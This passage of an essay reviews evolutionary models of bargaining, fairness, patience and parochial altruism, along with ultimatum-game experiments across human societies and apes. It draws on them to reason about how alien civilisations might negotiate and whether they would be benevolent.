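Bargaining with fixed neighbours has a similar effect. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each bargained with eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average. When the players drew new neighbours at random in every generation, fair division took over in only about 70 per cent of runs, so the improvement came from the fixed neighbours and not from the copying rule.

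Fairness spreads here from the edges of small patches of players who demand five. In the ten-piece game, a player just inside a patch collects five from each of her eight neighbours, or 40 in all. A player just outside it who demands six gets nothing from the three fair players next to her, so she collects at most 30 from her other five neighbours. Fair players on the border therefore copy the fair players behind them and keep demanding five, and their unfair neighbours soon start to demand five too.

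Random mistakes can also move a population out of the unequal mixture. H. Peyton Young proved that if players occasionally choose a demand at random, the population spends almost all its time at equal division in the very long run. But Alexander and Skyrms point out that 1,334 players in a population of 10,000 might have to switch from demanding six to demanding five at once. A species could easily die out before that happened.

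Other species also show this kind of assortment. Todd and Miller noted that living things tend to reproduce close to home, so neighbours are often relatives. Nearly any evolved alien should therefore have had ancestors who met their own kind more often than by chance.

### Where the cake comes from, and players who adapt

In Skyrms's game the players are given the cake, but in Wagner's version they first have to produce it together. Each player chooses whether to hunt a large animal with a partner or a small one alone. A lone hunter is sure of a small meal, while two who cooperate bargain over a bigger one. If the lone hunter's meal is worth more than a third of the shared one, nobody gains by cooperating and then taking the modest share. The modest players disappear, the greedy ones have nobody to exploit, and unequal division is no longer stable. Even when the lone hunter's meal is worth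 less than that, the hunters who do cooperate are more likely to divide equally than in the original game.

A good alternative to cooperation can also prevent cooperation. In the ordinary hunting game, without bargaining, if joint hunting yields 3 for each partner and hunting alone yields 2, only a third of starting points lead to joint hunting. We can probably assume that the ancestors of aliens with a radio telescope came to cooperate.

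*The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior* (Ellingsen, 1997) compares obstinate agents, who make the same demand of everyone, with sophisticated agents, who recognise what an opponent will do and adapt to it. When the size of the cake is certain, evolution favours obstinate agents who insist on at least half, and the only outcome is an equal split. Demanding more than half succeeds when many players give way, but it gets nothing from players who insist on half.

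If the size of the cake is uncertain, a fixed demand will sometimes be too large, so sophisticated agents can survive. Greedy agents benefit from their flexibility, so some bargains fail. On these assumptions, a species that evolved among predictable gains should be stubborn about equal shares, while one that evolved among unpredictable gains should include more opportunists.

### How selection can act on preferences

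In the models so far, each individual inherits a demand. People seem to inherit something less specific, such as a dislike of being cheated, and then work out what to do. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed the indirect evolutionary approach, in which individuals inherit preferences and choose rationally based on them, but how many offspring they leave depends on the food or money they actually get. Selection therefore acts on preferences only through the actions they lead to. A designer could choose an agent's preferences for the same effects, but in this approach nobody chooses them.

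In Güth and Yaari's model, a taste for punishing low offers in the ultimatum game can survive, even though acting on it uses up resources, because proposers can see which responders are vengeful. Vengeful responders then receive fair offers and never have to carry out their threat. But every responder would like to look vengeful, so it is not obvious that proposers could tell which ones really are.

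In *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, Huck and Oechssler (1998) therefore made the players anonymous. The cake has size 2, and a proposer offers either 1 or a small amount ε. Selfish responders accept either offer, and vengeful ones refuse ε. Everyone in a group of N people plays everyone else twice, once in each role.

Suppose that all proposers make the low offer. As a responder, a selfish player collects ε from each of the N − 1 others, and a vengeful player gives this up. As a proposer, though, the vengeful player meets one more selfish responder than a selfish player does, because a selfish player can't meet herself. That extra success is worth 2 − ε. Vengeful players do better overall if

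2 − ε > (N − 1)ε, which means N < 2/ε.

In a small enough group, a taste for revenge spreads until fair offers become the best choice for everyone. Proposers make fair offers because they fear being refused, so they don't need to care about fairness.

The condition requires the low offer, as a share of the cake, to be smaller than 1/N, where N is the group size. Vengeance against offers of 5 per cent can spread in groups of up to 19 people, but against offers of 30 per cent only in groups of two or three. So the model can explain why people in small groups would refuse very low offers, but not why laboratory subjects turn down much larger ones.

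The result also depends on what offspring inherit. When Huck and Oechssler let selection act on whole strategies instead of preferences, low offers almost always won. In a group where everyone offers half, players who would accept any offer do as well as those who would refuse low ones, so they can become more common. Low offers then start to earn more than equal ones.

### Whether others can see what you want

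*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) re-examined two well-known models that had produced responders who refused low offers, even though refusing never helps the refuser in either model. The main cause was that each mutant drew a new threshold, the smallest offer it would accept, at random between nothing and the full amount. Mutants' thresholds therefore averaged half the amount, whatever their parents' thresholds were. When Akdeniz and van Veelen made mutants differ only slightly from their parents, offers and thresholds both fell.

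They also describe how any such model conflicts with experimental data. If refusing can only do harm, a threshold of zero should be the most common, and higher thresholds should be progressively rarer. But in pooled data from eight sets of experiments, more people had thresholds between 25 and 50 per cent of the cake than below 25 per cent.

In the alternative Akdeniz and van Veelen favour, proposers sometimes discover a responder's threshold before making an offer. Refusing an offer is still a loss, but a responder known to refuse low offers receives better ones. Even partial knowledge raises the average threshold, and proposers then have to make larger offers to responders they know nothing about. If proposers always knew the threshold, responders would have all the advantage. Responders benefit from commitment here, as in Schelling's example, but natural selection creates the commitment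 instead of union members.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya treated the problem more generally in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). If players meet at random and can't see each other's preferences, players in a stable population behave as though they cared only about their own material payoffs. Wasteful outcomes can become unstable if players can see each other's preferences.

To see why, suppose everyone in a population gathers at a poor feeding ground, where each of two partners gets 1. At a better ground each would get 2, but a player who goes there alone gets nothing, so no selfish individual moves. Now add a few mutants who don't mind where they go. They follow the natives to the poor ground, but when two mutants recognise each other, they go to the better one. The mutants do at least as well as the natives in every meeting and better in some, so they spread.

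In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model, even a small chance of recognizing an opponent's preferences can upset a stable but wasteful habit. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) finds that this holds if players occasionally see their opponent's preferences perfectly, but that old habits stay stable if players get only a nearly worthless hint, even in every meeting. So a species whose members could read each other's faces or scents well would be more likely to evolve a concern for fairness, or a temper. It would have that trait even if we couldn't read those signs over a radio link.

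### Partly moral preferences

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, show how selection can favour something other than selfishness even when preferences are invisible. They keep preferences private and drop the assumption that players meet at random. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff from doing x when the other player does y. An individual of the type that they call *homo moralis* maximises

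(1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x).

The first part is ordinary self-interest. The second is what she would get if the other player acted as she does, which resembles Kant's test of whether one could want everyone to act that way. The number κ is her degree of morality. When κ is 0 she is an egoist, and when it is 1 she does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

Alger and Weibull's main result is that evolution selects the degree of morality that equals the index of assortativity. This index measures how much more likely individuals of a given type are than others to meet that type. It is one half for siblings who inherit their preferences from their parents, because if one sibling inherits a rare preference from one parent, the other has an even chance of inheriting it too.

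They apply this to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting. Mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 3, while a lone defector gets 7 and the cooperator she exploits gets 2. With a degree of morality κ, players cooperate with probability

(4κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. Up to κ = 1/4 they never cooperate, and from κ = 2/3 they always do. Siblings, with κ = 1/2, would cooperate two thirds of the time. A modest amount of assortment may thus produce a real moral preference with no visible effect in a particular game.

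The theorem covers a very wide range of possible preferences, and pure selfishness is generally unstable under any positive assortment if payoffs depend on what others do. This kind of morality evolved for dealings within a population, where a partner may well share one's type. Aliens and humans have no common ancestor, so the index of assortment between them is zero. We could benefit from the aliens' morality only if they applied it without checking who they were dealing with.

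### Fairness as a help in learning

The models of Güth and Yaari and of Alger and Weibull assume that players immediately reach an equilibrium of their own preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* criticises this common assumption because real agents may use other strategies. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell replaces it with learning. Pairs of players divide a cake 50 times, each demanding a quarter, a half or three quarters, and each keeps a running estimate of what the other will demand. Some players are selfish, while others are fair-minded and mark down any unequal division by a quarter of the gap.

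The fair-minded players earn more than the selfish ones whichever type they meet. Against a selfish partner, fair-minded players average 236 units over the 50 rounds and selfish players average 228. Against a fair-minded partner, the averages are 234 and 223. The fair-minded type therefore takes over from almost any starting point, without players needing to recognise each other's type.

The advantage comes partly from speed. Two fair-minded players settle on compatible demands after about three rounds, compared with six for two selfish ones, so they waste less cake. In mixed pairs, the fair-minded player is also less willing to settle for the small share, so an unequal division usually favours her. The advantage depends partly on the size of the unequal demands, and it nearly vanishes when they are 40 and 60 per cent. Still, long partnerships between individuals who start out ignorant of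 each other must be common among social animals, and a taste for equal shares may be useful simply because it is easy to predict.

### How patience might evolve

In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers tried to derive an actual discount rate. A mother can use resources now, or set them aside to help her daughter when the daughter reaches the mother's present age, one generation of T years later. The daughter shares half of her mother's genes, so a given benefit to her does half as much to spread those genes. Selection should therefore make the mother indifferent between one unit for herself today and two units for her daughter in T years. If she discounts at a steady rate ρ, then

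e^(−ρT) = 1/2, so ρ = (ln 2)/T.

With a human generation of 29 years, this gives 2.4 per cent a year. Rogers noted that this theory implies long-run real interest rates of about 2 per cent.

The formula gives a discount rate of 13.9 per cent for a species with five-year generations and 0.7 per cent for one with century-long generations. If two species bargain by quickly alternating offers, as in Rubinstein's model, the formula implies that they would divide the prize in proportion to their generation lengths. The species with century-long generations would get 78 per cent against humans. The discount rate also depends on how closely mother and daughter are related. A mother who cloned herself would share all her genes with her daughter, so the rate would be zero whatever the length of a generation.

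Rogers's derivation rests on only two facts about reproduction, and it may be wrong. In a 2008 comment on his paper, published in the same journal, Arthur Robson and Balázs Szentes argued that a discount of one half per generation does not follow once one works out properly how selection shapes transfers from mothers to daughters.

Robson and Larry Samuelson, in *Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2009), derive the discount rate from different quantities. If individuals face separate risks, selection favours a discount rate equal to the population's growth rate plus its death rate. The death rate counts because someone with a 2 per cent chance of dying each year may not live to have a child next year. If the population is growing, a child born later also makes up a smaller share of the total. Disasters that strike everybody at once push the discount rate above this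 sum.

The second theory does not directly use relatedness or generation length, so the two theories could give quite different figures for the same alien's patience. But long-lived species tend to have both long generations and low death rates, and under either theory they should be more patient. If we learned that the aliens lived for a thousand years, we could reasonably expect them to outwait us, though we couldn't calculate by how much. This assumes that the negotiator is as patient as an ordinary member of the species, which might not be true of a government or a religious order.

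### Altruism at home and hostility abroad

None of these models includes strangers from other groups, but *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, 2007) does. In its simulations of early human groups, each individual was either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them, which gives four types. Altruists helped their own group even though doing so left them worse off. Tolerant individuals gained from peaceful dealings with other groups, which hostile individuals missed out on.

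Neither altruism nor hostility could succeed by itself. Tolerant altruists made sacrifices to provide benefits that selfish members of their group received without contributing. Hostile egoists lost the gains from trade and left the fighting to others. Only hostile altruists would fight for the group. They did worse than other members of their group, but groups with many of them tended to win wars, and the winners' offspring then took over the losers' land.

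An example with invented numbers shows how this can work. Two groups have 100 members each, with 60 hostile altruists in the first and 20 in the second, or 40 per cent overall. The burdens of altruism and battle then reduce the proportions to 55 and 17 per cent. If nothing else happened, the type would be dying out. But if the first group wins and its descendants fill both territories, hostile altruists make up 55 per cent of the whole population, up from 40 per cent before the war.

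In Choi and Bowles's simulations, populations spent most of their time in one of two conditions. Either hostile altruists were common and wars were frequent, or most people were tolerant and selfish and groups lived in peace. An outsider who wants to trade would do better with the second population, although its members treat each other less generously.

If aliens made great sacrifices for one another, that would not necessarily be a good sign for Cowen's question about benevolence. On Choi and Bowles's account, such sacrifices could just as well result from a long history of war. In Alger and Weibull's model, however, assortment can produce moral preferences without any enemy. To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know whether the aliens' ancestors lived in small, distinct groups that often fought, and whether the winners usually replaced the losers. War would do much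 less to spread altruism if migrants constantly mixed the groups.

In both models, selection does not favour kindness to unrelated strangers for its own sake, because helping a stranger's offspring does not spread the helper's genes unless the helper gets something in return. Evolved benevolence towards outsiders is therefore most likely a by-product of a preference that evolved among relatives and neighbours and is applied more widely.

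### Robust and fragile results

A result is more trustworthy if several models produce it in different ways, and less so if a small change in one assumption reverses it. The table sorts the main results by these criteria.

| Result | What it needs | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Equals divide equally | Matching positions, and partners who are often of the same type | Robust |
| Bargainers insist on a minimum share | Others can sometimes tell who will refuse | Fairly robust |
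| Pure selfishness gives way to some morality | Assortment, and payoffs that depend on others | Robust in direction; the amount varies with assortment |
| Long-lived species are more patient | Low death rates or long generations | Fairly robust in direction |
| Anonymous players punish low offers | Very small groups, and inherited preferences instead of strategies | Fragile |
| The discount is one half per generation | Rogers's treatment of transfers to offspring | Fragile |
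| Altruism goes with hostility to outsiders | Frequent war between distinct groups | Fragile |

Even the robust results depend on which games the ancestors played. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, model a population that plays both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the second player cannot refuse. Selection produced a strong taste for reciprocity but little concern for equality as such. A species like that would reciprocate fair offers and refuse insulting ones, but might take everything from a party that could not respond. Güth and Napel (2006), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, admit that nobody knows how to model the whole "game of life" that shaped human preferences, and we know even less about the one that shaped aliens' preferences.

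Preferences also influence who plays with whom. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect approach is incomplete if it ignores this, because individuals may avoid a bad partner or move to another settlement. The amount of assortment then evolves too, rather than being fixed in advance by geography and family.

The finding about equal division holds only when the two sides are in matching positions, and first contact may not be like that. A species could have a firm rule of equal shares between equals and another, just as firm, for dealing with weaker parties.

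## Bargaining and cooperation experiments with humans and other animals

Experiments show what natural selection has produced on Earth, the one planet we can study, whereas the evolutionary models show what it could produce under stated assumptions. Researchers have run the ultimatum game with people in remote villages and, in simplified forms, with apes. A trait shared by many distantly related social animals is more likely in an alien than a trait found only in humans. A trait that differs between neighbouring villages can hardly count as a trait of the human species.

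### Ultimatum games in fifteen societies

University students play the ultimatum game in much the same way wherever they live. They offer 40 to 45 per cent of the money on average, and refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In 1996 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich tried the game with the Machiguenga, small-scale farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, and their offers averaged only 26 per cent. Graduate students in Los Angeles who followed the same procedure offered an average of 48 per cent.

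To find out whether this result was an anomaly, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, compared 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. In total, 564 pairs played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. The table gives some of the results.

| Society | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera whale hunters, Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (offers invented by the researcher) |
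| Aché, Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Gnau, Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |

The Tsimane accepted every offer, though nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers that gave them 20 per cent or less. The Gnau and their neighbours the Au refused offers above half about as often as offers below half. In their villages, accepting a large gift creates an obligation that the giver can call in at an awkward time, so people often turn down overly generous gifts.

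Other results also resemble daily life. Lamalera's whalers follow strict rules for dividing each catch among the crew, the sailmaker and many others. Hadza hunters also share their meat, but they complain about it and sometimes wait outside the camp until dark so they can sneak some home.

In about half of the societies, responders behaved much as if they cared only about money, but proposers did not in any of them. Proposers may have been generous partly out of caution. In six groups, the average offer was just above what even a very pessimistic person would have thought they needed to offer to avoid a refusal. But the Orma of Kenya, the Hadza and the Tsimane also gave away between 20 and 32 per cent in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse.

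Many dictators who gave money were probably doing what they thought the situation called for, which makes their giving weaker evidence of benevolence, or caring about the other player for that player's own sake. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (Jiménez-Buedo, 2026) describes later experiments in which dictators gave much less, or nothing, when they could hide their choice, and often took money from the other player when the rules let them.

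### Markets and community size

A person's age, sex, schooling or wealth did not consistently predict how they played. Two features of the whole society were better predictors, and together they accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers. The first was how much people relied on working with others outside the family, and the second combined trade, settlement size and political complexity. The field researchers ranked their societies on most of these features by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed, so the measures were subjective.

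*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010) reports a second round of experiments that used a better measure of trade, the share of a household's calories that it bought. This share ranged from none among the Hadza to all in Accra and in a community in rural Missouri. The 2,148 participants came from 15 populations, ten of them new, and played the ultimatum game, the dictator game and a game in which a bystander could pay to punish a stingy proposer. Offers were 2 to 3.4 points higher where people bought 20 percentage points more of their food.

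People in larger communities were more willing to punish. The statistical model predicted that in a community of 50 people, most responders would accept any offer, while in a community of 5,000, the most common minimum they would accept was half the money. Henrich argues that gossip and reputation can enforce good behaviour in a small community, but a large one needs people who will punish strangers. On this account, human fairness between strangers owes a lot to rules and institutions that spread over the past 10,000 years.

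The experiments can't show whether trade makes people fairer or fair-minded societies find it easier to trade. But they are evidence against the idea that selection gave all humans one fixed notion of a fair price.

### What human variation implies for other species

The 15 average offers in the first study have a mean of about 39 per cent and a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. If such averages follow a bell curve, about 19 in 20 new human societies should average between 23 and 55 per cent. We could not predict an alien civilisation's average offer more precisely than this even if it had our genes. Variation between human cultures therefore gives a rough minimum for how much civilisations differ, and different genes should add to it. In the earlier calculation about patience, the weight on the human example shrank as the variation between species grew.

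A civilisation that builds radio telescopes, unlike a foraging society, presumably depends on cooperation among very large numbers of individuals, so people in Pittsburgh or Tokyo may be a better guide to its behaviour than the Machiguenga. Students in those two cities and in Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Yogyakarta played the ultimatum game in similar ways. If large-scale cooperation requires fair dealing between strangers, aliens with radio should have something like it. But our only examples of such cooperation are human societies, and other kinds of minds may achieve it differently.

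Players in different cultures may also not have understood the game in the same way. The Machiguenga treated it as a bit of fun, and responders who got a low offer did not feel cheated, only unlucky not to have been chosen as the proposer. Jiménez-Buedo concludes that the game, unlike a thermometer, is not a standard instrument that measures the same trait everywhere. An alien might likewise see our opening offer as a gift, an insult or a game of chance, and we would then learn little about its sense of fairness from its reply.

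### Chimpanzees in the ultimatum game

Chimpanzees and bonobos are our closest living relatives. Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007), in *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, tested 11 chimpanzees in Leipzig. Two animals sat in adjoining cages in front of two trays. Each tray held one dish of raisins for each animal. One animal, the proposer, chose a tray and pulled it halfway. The other, the responder, could then pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it alone for a minute, after which the experimenter removed all the food.

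One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and two for the responder. The split on the other tray varied across four games. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher had already given people the same four choices, with money instead of raisins.

| What the proposer could have chosen instead (proposer/responder) | Chimpanzees who refused 8/2 | People who refused 8/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 5% | 44% |
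| 2/8 | 7% | 27% |
| 8/2 again | 11% | 18% |
| 10/0 | 14% | 9% |

People mind an unequal offer most when the proposer has passed over an equal one. The chimpanzees refused few unequal offers whatever the alternative was, and the slight upward trend in their column may be chance. When chimpanzee proposers could choose an equal split, they did so only a quarter of the time. Responders threw tantrums or made displays in less than 2 per cent of trials, compared with 40 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment in which the same animals lost food they already had.

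Jensen and colleagues checked that the chimpanzees understood the apparatus. When alone, the chimpanzees could pick the tray that would deliver more food to the partner's side, then walk round to eat it. But responders refused only 44 per cent of offers that gave them nothing. In trials where pulling could bring them no food, they still pulled about a third of the time, so habit probably explains some of their acceptances.

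*Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) reported the opposite result for proposers. The experiment replaced the trays with two coloured tokens. One token gave each chimpanzee three pieces of banana, and the other gave the proposer five and the responder one. The proposer handed a token to the responder, who could exchange it with the experimenter for the food. In a preliminary test with a passive partner, the four proposers chose the equal token 0 to 17 per cent of the time. When they needed the responder's cooperation, they chose it 58 to 92 per cent of the time. Young children who played for stickers also chose more equally when they needed their partner.

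The two groups disagree about which method is at fault. Proctor and colleagues object that the Leipzig chimpanzees had to understand a complicated machine, had food in full view, and could refuse only by sitting still. The last objection is serious because people also accepted most offers when Smith and Silberberg made them wait a minute to refuse.

Critics of the token experiment replied that none of its responders ever refused an offer, so it gave no evidence that they disliked unfair ones. Nobody had shown them that they could refuse. The change in the proposers' behaviour is also less clear than it looks, because two of the four chose the equal token at rates consistent with chance. Offering more when the other side can refuse is not a specifically human pattern either, since older Western adults tend to offer about as much in the dictator game, where the other side cannot refuse.

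The experiments had different results for what chimpanzees offer, but in both, the chimpanzees accepted nearly anything better than nothing. No chimpanzee in either experiment reliably gave up food to stop its partner from getting an unfair share.

### Bargaining when there is an alternative

Apes do refuse offers when refusing gets them more food. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021) gave responders an outside option. In half of the trials, the proposer could split six grapes or pellets equally or keep five and give the responder one. The responder could accept, or take two pieces from a separate compartment and leave the proposer with nothing. In the other trials, the proposer could split the six equally or keep one and give the responder five, and the responder's alternative was four pieces.

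The six chimpanzees and three bonobos behaved much like bargainers in the simplest economic theory. Proposers took the larger share less often when the responder had an alternative. Responders used the alternative more often after a selfish offer, and they accepted almost every offer when they had no alternative. Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano think the proposers probably learned from earlier refusals rather than foreseeing them.

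Competition for partners has a similar effect. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees made offers to a third, who could accept only one, and the offers rose over successive trials. People seem to try to attract partners even when the game gives them no reason to. UC Santa Barbara's *Dividing the Spoils of Cooperation* describes an experiment in which men gave up some of their winnings to treat physically stronger men better, as though they were starting a long partnership.

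An alien could respond to outside options in this way without any sense of fairness, as long as it noticed that the other side could go elsewhere. Any animal that chooses its partners should gain from noticing this.

### Do other animals object to unfairness?

In 2003, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal reported that capuchin monkeys often refused a piece of cucumber if a neighbour got a grape for the same task. Experimenters have since tried versions of this test on many species. But the neighbour keeps its grape even when the monkey refuses the cucumber. *Inequity aversion in dogs* (2018) points out that a person who refuses an unfair offer in the ultimatum game makes the outcome more equal, while an animal that refuses its reward in one of these tests usually makes it less equal.

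In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 18 species from 23 studies and found no sign overall that animals refused food because a partner was getting more. An animal that refuses food may instead be disappointed that a better food was available.

Chimpanzees retaliate when another chimpanzee steals from them. But in *No third-party punishment in chimpanzees* (2012), Riedl and colleagues found that even dominant chimpanzees did not punish one that had stolen from another chimpanzee. People in many of the societies Henrich studied gave up some of their own money to punish a proposer who had been stingy to a stranger. Punishing on behalf of others matters for trade because it protects those who can't retaliate themselves.

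### Helping, and who receives it

Benevolence is easier to detect when the helper gains nothing by helping. In the usual test, a chimpanzee chooses between food for itself alone and food for both itself and a neighbour. Several experiments found that chimpanzees disregarded the neighbour when choosing, and *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (2016) lists one in which they did so even when the neighbour reached for the food.

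Chimpanzees have acted more generously in experiments that use other methods. In *Touch-screen-guided task reveals a prosocial choice tendency by chimpanzees* (2018), mothers and their offspring chose from pictures on a screen. On average, the six chimpanzees picked the option that fed both animals 79 per cent of the time. But when they had to choose between feeding only themselves and feeding only the other, they preferred to feed themselves, even though the other was their mother or child. Chimpanzees may therefore be willing to help when they lose nothing by it, which requires giving only very little weight to the other's interests.

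Bonobos are more generous to outsiders. In Tan and Hare's *Bonobos share with strangers* (2013), they gave up some of their own food in return for the company of an unfamiliar bonobo. When they could not meet the stranger, they still helped it get food, but no longer gave away food they already had. Samuni and Surbeck's *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023) followed 31 wild adults from two neighbouring groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for two years. When the groups met, unrelated members of different groups groomed each other, shared food and formed alliances, often with no immediate return. The most cooperative bonobos tended to seek each other out, as in models where similar individuals interact more often.

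Chimpanzees are often violent when they meet a neighbouring group, and bonobos are less so, though their ancestors separated only one or two million years ago. Attitudes to outsiders can therefore diverge quite quickly, even between species with very similar bodies and brains. An alien's intelligence, or its sociability within its own group, would be a poor guide to how it treats outsiders.

How a species raises its young may help explain where unprompted kindness comes from. Burkart and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including human children. An animal could pull a handle to bring food within reach of the others in its group, but if it let go to take some for itself, the food rolled away. The best predictor of how often a species provided food was how much individuals other than the mother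 helped care for infants, which worked far better than rival explanations such as brain size. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys whose whole family carries and feeds the young, were among the most helpful, and humans fitted the pattern.

If we learned that an alien species raised its young communally, we would have some reason to expect it to help without being asked. The evidence is weaker than a sample of 15 species might suggest, because most of the primates that share infant care heavily belong to one family of monkeys. It is also limited because the helpers in the experiment were feeding members of their own group.

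Two studies from 2025 found this kind of help outside the primates. Earl and colleagues, in *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird*, analysed 40 breeding seasons of superb starlings in Kenya. The birds preferred to help relatives, but they also helped particular unrelated birds, and some pairs swapped the roles of parent and helper over the years. Sun and colleagues found that mice licked and bit unconscious companions and pulled at their tongues, which helped the companions recover. They did this more for familiar mice than for strangers.

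### Insects that cooperate without goodwill

Ants, termites and many bees and wasps cooperate on a scale that no other animals except humans approach. Most workers raise the queen's offspring and have few or none of their own. Kinship explains how this could begin. If a queen mates with only one male, a worker is on average as closely related to her mother's other offspring as she would be to her own. Even a small gain in efficiency from raising siblings is then enough for selection to favour helping. *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (Hughes et al., 2008) examined 267 species of bees, wasps and ants. In all eight lineages that had separately evolved worker castes, the early queens had mated only once.

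This devotion usually stops at the edge of the colony. Ants recognise nestmates by a chemical coating on their bodies, and often attack ants that smell different. Giraud, Pedersen and Keller (2002), in *Evolution of supercolonies*, described a population of Argentine ants that stretches about 6,000 kilometres around the coast of southern Europe. Workers from opposite ends accept each other even though they are now hardly related, but they fight to the death with ants from a second population in Spain.

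An alien civilisation organised in this way could cooperate on a huge scale without markets, fairness between strangers or kindness towards outsiders. Ants therefore weaken the argument that a society large enough to build a radio telescope must have learned to treat strangers fairly. But insect colonies have not developed that kind of technology, and a species that relied on a chemical badge might find it hard to run a changing economy.

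### Patience and risk

Most animals will wait only seconds for a larger meal. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Human Patience*, Rosati and colleagues (2007) let chimpanzees and people choose between two pieces of food now and six pieces two minutes later. The chimpanzees waited more often than the people, though people became more patient when the reward was money. We can't infer much from animal experiments about the patience that would matter in a negotiation by radio, where a reply might take decades.

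Attitudes to risk vary even between closely related species. *A fruit in the hand or two in the bush?* (Heilbronner et al., 2008) found that chimpanzees preferred a gamble to a safe reward, while bonobos preferred the safe reward. Among humans, Henrich and colleagues found that the Mapuche of Chile and the Sangu of Tanzania liked risk in small gambles, although economists usually assume that people dislike it. We have little reason to expect an alien to have any particular attitude to risk.

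### Common traits, peculiar traits and shared ancestry

Cowen's first question was which traits are overrepresented in humans. The table compares humans with the other animals that researchers have studied.

| Trait | Standing | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring kin and familiar partners | Common | Insects, birds, mice and primates |
| Making better offers to partners who can go elsewhere | Probably common | Chimpanzees and bonobos; few other species tested |
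| Helping without being asked | Common where others share infant care | Marmosets, tamarins and humans |
| Friendly dealings with outsiders | Uncommon, but not only human | Humans and bonobos |
| Giving up a gain to deny a partner an unfair share | Looks peculiar to humans | Many human societies, though not all; no clear animal case |
| Paying to punish a wrong done to a stranger | Looks peculiar to humans | Humans do it; chimpanzees did not |
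| Rules of fairness for anonymous strangers | Looks peculiar to humans | Strongest in large human societies with markets |
| Attitude to risk | No clear pattern | Differs between chimpanzees and bonobos, and among humans |
| Patience over years or decades | Silent | Animal tests last minutes |
| Keeping a promise or a formal agreement | Silent | The animal tests have no equivalent |
| Benevolence towards another intelligent species | Silent | No case to observe |

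Shared ancestry makes the common traits look more certain than they are. Suppose that humans, chimpanzees and bonobos all have some trait. If each had evolved it separately, that would be three successes in three trials, and by Laplace's rule the next species would have a four in five chance of having it too. But if all three inherited it from one ancestor, evolution produced it only once, and the chance drops to two in three. Traits that arose separately in distant lineages, such as helping to raise another's young, are better evidence. But even these lineages are not fully independent, because starlings, ants and people all inherited the same genetic code and much of the same basic machinery for building nerve cells.

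Henrich faced a small version of this problem when comparing human societies. People who belonged to a world religion seemed to make higher offers, but the effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for continent. Researchers who compare animals can make a similar correction with a family tree of the species, but that tree covers only life on Earth.

A trait that seems unique to humans could still be nearly universal among the aliens we might hear from, if a species needs it to build a radio. We know of only one technological species, so we can't tell whether rules of fairness between strangers are such a trait.

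## What advanced technology suggests about benevolence

Cowen asks whether it matters that the aliens have shown superior technology. It matters less than it seems to, because we should already expect almost any aliens we hear from to be ahead of us. Humans have been able to signal between stars for about a century. If civilisations with radio typically last a million years, the chance that another would also be in its first century when we heard from it is only about one in 10,000.

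We can learn more by asking what a civilisation must have been like to last that long or spread that far. If some disaster wipes out hostile species more often than benevolent ones, the survivors will be more benevolent on average than the original species were. For example, if a species that is benevolent towards outsiders is twice as likely to survive as one that isn't, the odds that a species is benevolent are twice as high among the survivors as they were before the disaster.

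### Do aggressive species destroy themselves?

Carl Sagan and William Newman gave the best-known reason for optimism in a 1983 passage, which the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). They argued that civilisations devoted to territory and violence do not last long once they have weapons that can destroy them. Nearly every state and individual in a surviving civilisation must have learned to live with other groups in mutual respect. The societies that last long enough to colonise much of the galaxy would then be the least likely to attack anybody.

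The longer the danger lasts, the stronger this filter becomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hostile species has a 10 per cent chance of destroying itself in each century after it invents such weapons, and a benevolent one has a 5 per cent chance. After 1,300 years, about 51 per cent of the benevolent species and 25 per cent of the hostile ones would survive, a ratio of two to one. If the danger passed after two centuries, the ratio would be only 1.1 to 1. If it lasted 10,000 years, the ratio would exceed 200 to 1, though hardly any species of either kind would be left.

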